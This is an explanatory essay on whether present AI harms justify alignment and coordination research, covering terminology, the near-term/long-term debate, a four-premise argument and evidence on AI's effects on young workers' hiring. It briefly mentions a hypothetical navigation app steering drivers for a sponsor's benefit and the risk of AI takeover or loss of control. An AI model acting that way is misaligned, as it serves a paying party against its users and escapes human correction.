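# Near-term harms as a reason for AI alignment and coordination research

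## What does it mean to say that present harms justify alignment research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research studies how to get AI systems to try to do what people want. Coordination research studies how companies, governments and ordinary people can reach and keep agreements that benefit them all, such as an agreement among AI companies to test new systems before releasing them. Fear about the future drove much of the early work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether machines more capable than any human might escape control and cause human extinction.

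A different case for the same research starts from systems already in use. Employers sort job applications with AI, and social media companies use it to choose what people see. The argument is that if such systems do damage, that is reason enough to fund alignment and coordination research, whatever anyone expects AI to be like in ten years. Near-term harm here means damage that AI systems already in use are doing now or will foreseeably do soon. Present harm is the part that has already happened.

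### The vocabulary

A system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it answers to want. Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for the fastest road to the airport. If the app searches for the fastest road but sends the driver into roadworks because its map is outdated, it is aligned but mistaken, and a better map would fix the problem. If it picks a slower road because a petrol chain pays the app's owner for passing traffic, it is misaligned, and updating the map won't help. "Trying" is shorthand when applied to a computer program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) refers instead to a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

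They add that the humans in question may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, and that whether a system counts as aligned can depend on which group is meant. The app with the petrol detour serves its owner well, so it has direct alignment (pursuing the operator's goals), but it lacks social alignment (pursuing goals that also account for the effects on everyone else). Researchers disagree about which of these "alignment" should cover. According to Roytburg and Miller, people in AI safety tend to frame alignment as a problem of control, and people in AI ethics as a problem of justice. Some dislike the word altogether. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that "misalignment" is a euphemism for a biased automated decision that deprives someone of a job.

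Misalignment often starts when developers train a system on a proxy objective, a measurable target such as clicks, instead of what people care about. The same problem can occur without AI. A call centre manager who wants satisfied customers may pay staff by the number of calls they finish, because calls are easy to count. Staff then shorten their calls, and customers ring back angrier.

A coordination problem can arise even when nobody has the wrong goal. Each party's best choice, taken alone, leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. If one person at a concert stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with the same view as before. Competing companies face the same problem when they keep cutting safety precautions to stay ahead of each other, which Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Bengio and colleagues use "miscoordination"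 more narrowly, for cases where the parties share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions, as when two people in a corridor both step to the same side.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A neighbour who practises the drums at midnight creates a harmful one, and a person who gets vaccinated creates a beneficial one by helping to protect the rest of the office. The drummer disturbs others without losing sleep, whereas in some group problems everyone both causes the harm and suffers from it. The distinction matters for AI because a system can do exactly what its paying customer wants and still harm other people.

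Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. A single system could keep a firm's accounts, teach a child to read, design a bridge and argue an appeal. Definitions differ on how capable the system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it breaks into ten abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the score. It proposes a fixed standard because the criteria for AGI had shifted each time a system mastered another task. A more demanding definition comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's AGI must beat a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work,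 for no more than five times what a human costs.

Timelines are estimates of how soon AGI will arrive. A parent who talks a teenager out of training as a translator because of AI is acting on a timeline, even if the parent has never heard the term. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates existential risks from catastrophic ones by whether recovery remains possible, and counts a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential. The Black Death was a catastrophe by this definition, because it killed a large part of Europe's population but Europe recovered.

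### Two labels for four different things

For about a decade, people have divided this subject into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described AI experts as split over superintelligence, a computer smarter than humans across a wide range of domains. Some thought the scale of a possible takeover justified acting now, even if such a machine was centuries off. Others thought the fear was premature and preferred to work on problems with existing AI, such as race and gender bias and injuries from self-driving cars. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two groups futurists, who claim that attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI, and presentists, who claim that it should go to existing and near-term AI.

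Both groups are older than their labels. Baum traces the futurists to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned of a self-improving machine that would far surpass human intelligence. Early predictions of human-level machines then failed, funding and enthusiasm shrank in the so-called AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, which is where the presentists come from. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the dispute in 2014, just as new training methods were making AI more useful and more impressive. The groups differ in motive as well as topic. Many presentists have an engineer's distaste for speculation, while many futurists start from the moral premise that a future life counts as much as a present one. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong also leads some futurists to pass over racial bias in favour of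 larger future stakes.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain ones such as broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it a mistake to see the issues as disconnected, because current research directions and policies can shape what happens much later. The communities have still stayed apart. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of research collaborations fall within one or the other, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 95.4% of 3,555 papers as not engaging with the divide.

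The terms "long-term" and "near-term" are both misleading. Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that as late as 2021 people tended to measure timelines in decades, but by 2024 many estimates had come down to single-digit years. Calling something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion, so Häggström proposes dropping the term. Bias and inequality, which are called "near-term", will be around for the foreseeable future, as Bristow and colleagues point out, and the label can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted.

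The most useful repair is older than either complaint. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of the two labels and found that they did not even measure the same thing. In one of them, near-term issues are those that society is grappling with today, which is a matter of dates, while long-term issues are those that arise with much more advanced AI, which is a matter of technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

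- capabilities: whether the concern is with current systems or with much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it is with immediate effects on society or with effects much further into the future;
- certainty: whether the effects are well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether effects of every size matter, or mainly the very large ones.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. "Near" could refer to either of the first two. Certainty and extremity have little to do with time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as competing motives, with some people wanting to work on problems they can understand well and others on problems that could affect everyone.

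Confusing the dimensions has led people to argue past one another. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as being about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet and how much that work mattered, rather than about when superhuman AI would arrive.

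Three cases in the table illustrate the dimensions. The first row describes a program that learned to rank job applicants from a firm's past hiring decisions and ranks women below equally qualified men.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Current | Mostly immediate | Fairly high | Serious for each applicant; total depends on how many employers use it |
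| Lasting damage to public trust from today's systems | Current | Years to decades | Middling to low | Potentially a whole society |
| Takeover by a future system | Much more advanced | Start date disputed; possibly permanent | Low | As extreme as any harm can be |

The old labels work tolerably for the hiring tool, which is "near-term" on every dimension, and for takeover, which is close to "long-term" on every dimension. They don't work for damage to public trust, because current technology causes it but its worst effects lie well ahead. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes a case in which language models become a routine part of fake online personas and corrupt the supply of information that democratic government depends on. People who sort problems by how advanced the AI is will group this with the hiring tool,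 while people who sort by how long the consequences last will group it with takeover, and it may well be that neither group works on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers were neglecting this kind of case, the long-run effects of existing systems, and said they had chosen their own work partly for that reason.

The other rows are also harder to classify than they look. A single rejection is immediate, but years of rejections affect pensions, careers and who sits on the next hiring panel, and Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices of this sort could become irreversible. Takeover shows a weakness in their own scheme, because "impacts" has to cover both when a harm starts and how long it lasts. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and treat its likelihood as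 uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme. If it happened in 2028, it would be near-term judged by when it started but long-term judged by its duration, since it might never end.

Whether a harm counts as near-term in this argument depends on the capabilities of the system that causes it. Damage to public trust counts if systems now in use are causing it or foreseeably will soon, however long the damage lasts, but takeover by a much more advanced system does not.

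### What counts as safety research

It is also unclear which research the argument is meant to support, because people use "AI safety" in a wide sense and a narrow one. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the wide sense the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. All three cases in the table qualify. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems, so work on the hiring tool does not qualify at all, or only at the margin. (They also discuss, and reject, an Engineering Conception that admits only work using the methods of safety engineering.)

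Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers say they use the wide sense but in practice use the narrow one. They find the narrow sense in how organisations describe themselves. One example is the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical researchers, whose main stated reason for existing is that powerful misaligned AIs may pose the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

They prefer the wide sense for two reasons. First, it fits what the field does. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods largely don't depend on the size of the harm. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces instructions for making a bomb: its training text contained such things. A definition that covers the bomb instructions but not the hate speech therefore divides a single problem. Second, a field that defines itself by catastrophe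 will give research on present harms the lowest priority before anyone has asked how much good that research would do.

One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the field would rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, so work on catastrophes would still come first if it were expected to prevent the most. They suspect that it would not come first, but the definition does not depend on this guess. Someone can therefore accept the Safety Conception, and so agree that a study of biased hiring tools is safety research, while still thinking that the study should get no funding.

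### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for doing alignment and coordination research because of near-term harm needs four premises.

1. Harm: the damage that AI systems are doing at present is substantial.
2. Cause: much of that damage comes from misalignment or failed coordination.
3. Remedy: research on alignment and coordination can reduce it.
4. Worth: the research repays its cost compared with other uses of the money.

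The harm premise doesn't justify alignment research by itself, because the harm may have a cause other than misalignment. People who make the argument in conversation often stop at that premise. Suppose the hiring tool turns away thousands of qualified women. If its developers wanted it to find good workers but trained it on past hiring decisions, a proxy objective that carried over old prejudice, the cause is misalignment. But if the employer wanted fewer women and got them, the tool is directly aligned and the employer is the problem. In that case, research on making tools follow their operators' wishes would make things worse.

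Even if the proxy was to blame, the remedy premise can still fail, because there may already be a standard audit that would expose the bias in an afternoon but no law requiring firms to run it. In that case, the applicants need a law and some inspectors. And even if research would help, the worth premise fails if spending the same money on those inspectors would have helped more.

A research programme prevents damage worth *D* × *m* × *r* each year, where *D* is the yearly damage, *m* is the share of it that comes from misalignment or failed coordination, and *r* is the fraction of that share the programme could prevent. With invented figures of $10 billion, 30% and 5%, that comes to $150 million a year. If the programme costs $100 million, it covers its cost, but it still doesn't satisfy the worth premise if spending the same amount on inspectors would prevent $200 million of damage.

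Since the terms multiply, a vast harm adds nothing to the case if research cannot reduce it, while a modest harm that is easy to remedy may justify a good deal of research. It also follows that the premises must all be true of the same harm. If someone establishes the harm premise with figures on lost jobs, the cause premise with an example from social media and the remedy premise with an experiment on chatbots, the three premises are true but do not together justify the research.

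Putting a dollar figure on *D* also hides moral choices. Prunkl and Whittlestone find that differing priorities rest partly on moral convictions, such as the belief that society should help the worst off first. Someone who holds that belief will give more weight to a loss suffered by a rejected applicant with no savings than to an equal loss suffered by a shareholder. Some complaints may not belong in *D*. A woman who asks why the tool rejected her may be entitled to an answer even if it prevents no further harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accordingly leave some work on transparency, legitimacy and justice outside AI safety. The argument from near-term harm can't justify that work, which needs a separate defence.

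### Three conclusions of different strength

"Present harms justify alignment research" can mean at least three things.

The weak conclusion is that present harms justify some research of this kind. A single project that satisfies all four premises is enough to establish it. Anyone who denies it has to make the strong claim that no such project exists.

The middle conclusion is that present harms justify the research now being done. For this conclusion, the premises have to be true of actual, funded projects, and researchers chose many of those projects with other systems in mind. Scalable oversight, for example, looks for ways to supervise models whose knowledge or ability exceeds the supervisor's. Other researchers study the theoretical question of whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to seek power. Such work may or may not help people whom AI is harming today. Each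 project needs its own *m* and *r*, since a good result for one project is little evidence about another.

The strong conclusion is that research on present harms should be preferred to work on possible catastrophes. Unlike the other two conclusions, it requires comparing the good that money does when spent on reducing present harms with the good it might do when spent on preventing disasters that may never come. The worth premise supplies this comparison only if "other uses of the money" includes preventing catastrophes. If the phrase covers only ordinary alternatives, such as inspectors, retraining or consumer protection, all four premises can be true without settling whether the strong conclusion is true.

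People switch between the three conclusions quite easily. A presentist may defend the weak conclusion, which few people dispute, and then treat the strong one as proven. A laboratory may do something similar with the middle conclusion, citing harms that everybody recognises to justify a programme it designed around a future machine.

### With the chance of AGI set to zero

Defenders of the argument often add that it is "independent of timelines", which is attractive because forecasts vary so widely. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027 but, as Lee complains, did not define it. The LEAP panel, using a demanding definition, gave a median of 2050 in a spring 2026 survey. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably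 arrive during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed things down. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

Past forecasts of AI progress also don't inspire much trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics did worst, and AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. A research budget is poorly justified if it makes sense only when one of these groups is right.

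However, an argument can leave the date of AGI open and still depend on AGI arriving. Someone who says "AGI may come in five years or in fifty, and this research is worthwhile either way" still assumes that it will come. The strict test of independence is whether the conclusion would hold if the chance of AGI were zero.

Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives. Let *B* be the value of the near-term harm that a research programme prevents, the product *D* × *m* × *r* from before, and let *F* be the value of the further harm it would prevent if AGI came. Let *K* be the good that the same money would do in ordinary uses. The whole case for the programme is then

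*B* + *pF* > *K*.

If *p* is zero, the second term is zero and the test becomes *B* > *K*, so the near-term benefits alone must exceed the cost. If *B* is $150 million and *K* is $100 million, the programme passes, and raising *p* cannot make it fail as long as *F* is not negative. If *B* is $60 million instead, the programme may still be an excellent idea for someone who expects AGI, but the case for it depends on timelines.

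The test rules out a very common defence, that work on today's chatbots is practice for controlling a future superintelligence. This defence needs what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call an auxiliary premise, that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones. The premise may be true, but it cannot support the defence when *p* is zero, because there is then no future AGI for the lessons to carry over to.

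Setting *p* to zero is a stipulation, not a forecast. AI systems may still improve and spread as long as they stop short of AGI, and the harm they will foreseeably do soon still counts. How far they can improve depends on the definition of AGI. Ruling out AGI in the LEAP panel's sense still allows systems that replace a great many experts at six times the cost. Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower bar, the abilities of a well-educated adult, and ruling out every system that clears it leaves less near-term harm to count. A careful defender would use the lower bar for the test.

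Setting the probability to zero is a hard test for the weak and middle conclusions, but a very easy one for the strong conclusion. In Baum's account, the futurist case is that transformative AI deserves attention as long as there is some nonzero chance that it could, say, take over the world. If the chance is exactly zero, that case no longer applies, and even research that does little good on present harms beats research on takeover. Someone who wants the strong conclusion to be independent of timelines has to show that present harms should come first even when *p* is high and AGI is close.

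Even if the probability of AGI were zero, the contest between present harms and catastrophic risks would not entirely disappear, because some catastrophes do not require AGI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, this risk is like the hiring tool in capabilities, since it comes from current technology, but closer to a takeover in extremity. A defender of the strong conclusion would have to weigh it against present harms regardless of AGI timelines.

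## What has AI done to work so far?

The harm premise holds that AI is already doing substantial damage. To test it for work, we need to ask whether people in jobs that AI can do have fared worse than other people and, if so, whether AI is the reason. Economists have learned a good deal about the first question since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they still disagree about the second.

Company announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on work. According to a research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, a chief executive looks better blaming layoffs on AI than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Payroll data, household surveys and hiring records are more reliable, but economists first need a way to tell which jobs AI is likely to affect.

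### How economists measure exposure

An occupation's exposure to AI is how much AI could do its tasks or help with them. American researchers often start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For one common measure, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate how susceptible each task was to automation by such models. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. In a hypothetical example, if a language model could handle six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks but only one of a roofer's ten, the bookkeeper would score 0.6 and the roofer 0.1. Researchers then rank the occupations by score and usually divide them into five groups.

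A high exposure score doesn't mean that a job is about to disappear. AI may, for example, make bookkeepers so much faster that more firms can afford one. Other measures therefore track what people use AI for. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its model Claude, which separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which Claude helps them do it. According to Brookings, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

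Economists compare changes in employment between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. A recession that cuts employment by 5% in both groups doesn't affect the comparison. But the comparison isolates the effect of AI only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without it. Bookkeepers and roofers differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and most of the dispute is about those other differences.

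### The gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, revised in August) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people in the United States. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

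Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. This left employment of exposed young workers 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

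A hypothetical town has 100 young bookkeepers and 100 young roofers. Three and a half years later, it has 89 young bookkeepers and 110 young roofers. If bookkeeping had kept pace with roofing, it would also have 110, so the shortfall is 21, or 19% of 110. Eleven of the 21 are a drop from the original 100, and the other ten are growth that didn't happen. This could happen without anyone losing a job, because the group shrinks when people turn 26 and firms don't hire younger workers to replace them.

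The shortfall can also grow when people find other work. Suppose that five of the new roofers would have become bookkeepers if firms had been hiring. There would then be 94 bookkeepers and 105 roofers, and the shortfall would be about 10%. Because they became roofers instead, the measured shortfall is nearly twice that, although all five have jobs. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. However, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

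The shortfall is widening, up from 15% on the same measure in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and layoffs don't explain the gap among young workers. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the gap came from hiring.

AI's effect on employment also depends on how people use it. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. Their employment grew about ten percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, and the effect shrank with age. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude for help, which is relevant to whether AI designed to support workers could reduce the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at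 textbook knowledge, which is most of what a 23-year-old brings to a job, and worse at knowledge gained through years of practice.

They describe their results as early indicators and not as estimates of what AI has caused.

### Why other studies find less

Three studies from the following months seem less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment from June to August 2026, when a new class was entering the job market. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people were taking longer to find jobs, not because they were leaving them faster. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), which the central bank published in October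 2026, found fewer permanent hires of young people but no clear fall in headcount.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Number employed | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Fairlie and Wu | American graduates aged 22–25, against older graduates and young people without degrees | Unemployment, with and without people who want a job but aren't searching | No significant rise in summer 2026 |
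| Kaymak | American workers in more and less exposed occupations | Unemployment, and moves into and out of it | Larger rise in exposed occupations, especially for the young |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Young French workers in more and less exposed occupations; firms with intensive AI use and other firms | Permanent hires and contract endings; total staff | Larger fall in hires; no significant difference in total staff |

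The example of a graduate who wanted a junior programming job and didn't get one can help reconcile the American results. If she works in a café instead, she is missing from the count of exposed young workers, but she isn't unemployed. The official unemployment rate includes her if she is still searching, but not if she wants a job and has stopped searching for now. Fairlie and Wu count people who have stopped searching in this way as "sidelined" unemployed, which adds nearly two percentage points to the graduate rate, and still find no significant rise in 2026. If she goes back to university, she drops out of their sample. Hiring for exposed jobs can therefore fall a long way before graduate unemployment rises.

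Their comparison can also miss damage that built up before 2026. They compare the summer of 2026 with those of the four previous years, since unemployment among young graduates is always highest in summer. But the shortfall in the payroll data had already reached 15% by July 2025, and damage already present in earlier summers doesn't show up as a jump in the latest one. A slow deterioration fits both studies. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, in *What is really happening to jobs*, a research review from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect benchmark, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

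Fairlie and Wu's result is still not evidence of harm. It counts against the forecast by Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years.

Three of the Federal Reserve's regional banks disagree about which workers are finding it harder to get jobs. The Dallas Fed attributes the fall in young employment mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as many graduates do, rather than to unemployed people finding jobs more slowly. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed agree with Kaymak that job-finding rates fell more for people in highly exposed occupations. They also found the largest decline among people with stable work histories, so the difficulty may not be confined to beginners. All three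 banks attribute the problem to hiring rather than layoffs, but a study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

The French results show how hiring can fall while headcount barely changes. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. Suppose a firm of 100 used to hire 20 people a year and lose 20. With falls of 28% and 23%, it now hires about 14 and loses about 15. Its staff shrinks by only about one person a year, even though it hires about six fewer people.

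The most serious doubt about the 19% figure concerns the sample, because ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and have a higher share of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their data against the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, a gap within the margin of error. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights responses may account for part of the discrepancy, since the survey gap grows to 4.7 points without weights.

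The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. The payroll result is therefore well supported for much office work, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

### What else could explain the gap

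The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. *Looking for the Ladder* (Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, 2026), from the think tank EIG, found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations started falling that year, before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the timing fits higher borrowing costs better than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) also found an early decline.

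Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates also barely changed their estimate, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. (This estimate compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so it differs slightly from the 19%.) The adjustment is weaker than it looks, as they acknowledge, because it relies on a measure from before 2020 that mostly captures goods-producing industries. It may miss the effect of higher rates on consultancies or software firms.

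A second possible explanation, that firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake, would account for only part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, youth employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30, to about 17 points below its level in 2018 and 2019. A correction should have stopped when relative employment returned to that level around November 2022, but the decline continued for another three and a half years.

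Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would give remote firms less reason to hire them, and many remote jobs are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler used professional profiles and job postings and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method with payroll data and found that the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was associated with remote work.

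Adjusting for education weakens the case for the AI explanation the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, their estimate of the gap drops from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample from 19 to a statistically insignificant 6. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for some other reason. But AI may be hurting graduates because it does what they learned at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can hardly settle this because there are almost no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with; no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates.

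A general hiring slump would hurt young people even without AI, because they are more likely to be looking for work. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of every kind. It attributes a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly for new graduates.

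AI probably explains part of the gap, and more of its later growth than its start. The models of 2022 could do little of a junior analyst's job. Mahoney and colleagues note that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline for entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, when models were much better and more firms were using them. The pattern by type of use also points to AI, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt beginners most in the occupations where people hand their tasks to Claude. Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed likewise concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

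### Pay and working conditions

Pay has moved much less than hiring. In the ADP data, trends in base salary differ little by age or exposure to AI, but these figures exclude the bonuses and shares that make up much of the income in some exposed jobs. Average weekly pay has risen 7.5% nationally since autumn 2022, 8.5% in the most exposed industries and 16.7% in computer systems design, according to Dallas Fed figures reported by the Dallas Express.

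Averages like these can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a team has two seniors on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, average pay is $75,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $83,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following people who stayed with the same firm. Their real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link to exposure. Firms tend to avoid cutting pay, so hiring may change first.

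Mahoney and colleagues describe a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records. It found that AI had rearranged people's tasks but had not changed their employment, hours or earnings.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from China. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links each standard-deviation increase in AI exposure to wages about 17.5% lower in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT. It controls for three other shocks of the period, but the effect is remarkably large for a technology that firms had barely begun to use. The estimate for 2024 was roughly half as large and no longer statistically significant. This justifies further study of wages outside the United States and Europe, but it isn't enough to establish a general fall in wages.

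AI can also make a job worse without changing the pay. In algorithmic management, software sets shifts, allocates tasks or rates performance, and an employee may have nobody to argue with about a bad rating. Payroll data don't measure these harms. The closest evidence in the Brookings review is a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that exposure to AI increased working hours and reduced employees' satisfaction. The study covers AI at work in general, so it doesn't separately measure the harm from automated supervision. That harm may be serious for the employees affected, but its total size is unknown.

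### Gains for workers and customers

A fair account of AI's harms has to weigh them against its benefits. In one study that Mahoney and colleagues review, an AI assistant in a large call centre raised the number of problems that staff resolved per hour by 15%. Novices and less skilled staff improved by 30%. The most skilled staff got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In another, programmers with an AI coding tool finished a task 56% faster, and the less experienced programmers gained the most.

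In these results, AI seems to help beginners who have a job, but the payroll data suggest that it may be keeping others from getting one. Both effects could have the same cause. If AI lets five novices handle the calls that used to take six, the five do better work and the firm doesn't need to hire a sixth. If there were more calls to answer, the firm might still employ six.

Not everyone who uses AI benefits from it. When researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the less skilled ones earned lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early in 2026, but only 31% of those using it had seen productivity gains.

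A gain in productivity doesn't necessarily go to the worker, either. The call centre may pay its staff more, but it may also keep the money, charge its clients less or give callers a quicker answer. Customers benefit in the last two cases, and a small saving for each of millions of people could outweigh a large loss for a few thousand. Experiments on task speed don't measure those savings, so the benefit to consumers is largely unknown.

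### How much harm is established

There is strong evidence that young people in both the United States and France have had more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI since 2022. AI probably caused some of this, but that has not been proven. There has been no mass unemployment or general fall in wages. According to Mahoney and colleagues, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed.

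In France, Le Monde Informatique reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the most exposed occupations. If that is the whole 28% decline, a fall of 7.5%, like the one in the least exposed occupations, would account for about 20,000 of them. That leaves roughly 55,000 missing hires a year to be explained by AI and other causes. A missing hire may mean that someone searches for a few extra months or that they never enter the profession. These are very different harms, and none of these studies tracks rejected applicants to find out which is more common.

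The harm premise therefore holds only in a modest form for work. Any dollar estimate of the damage should be a wide range, with a low end close to zero after subtracting the gains to other workers and to customers. The losses fall mainly on people early in their careers, so someone who gives priority to the worst off may consider them substantial even if the total is small.

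## What has AI done to markets so far?

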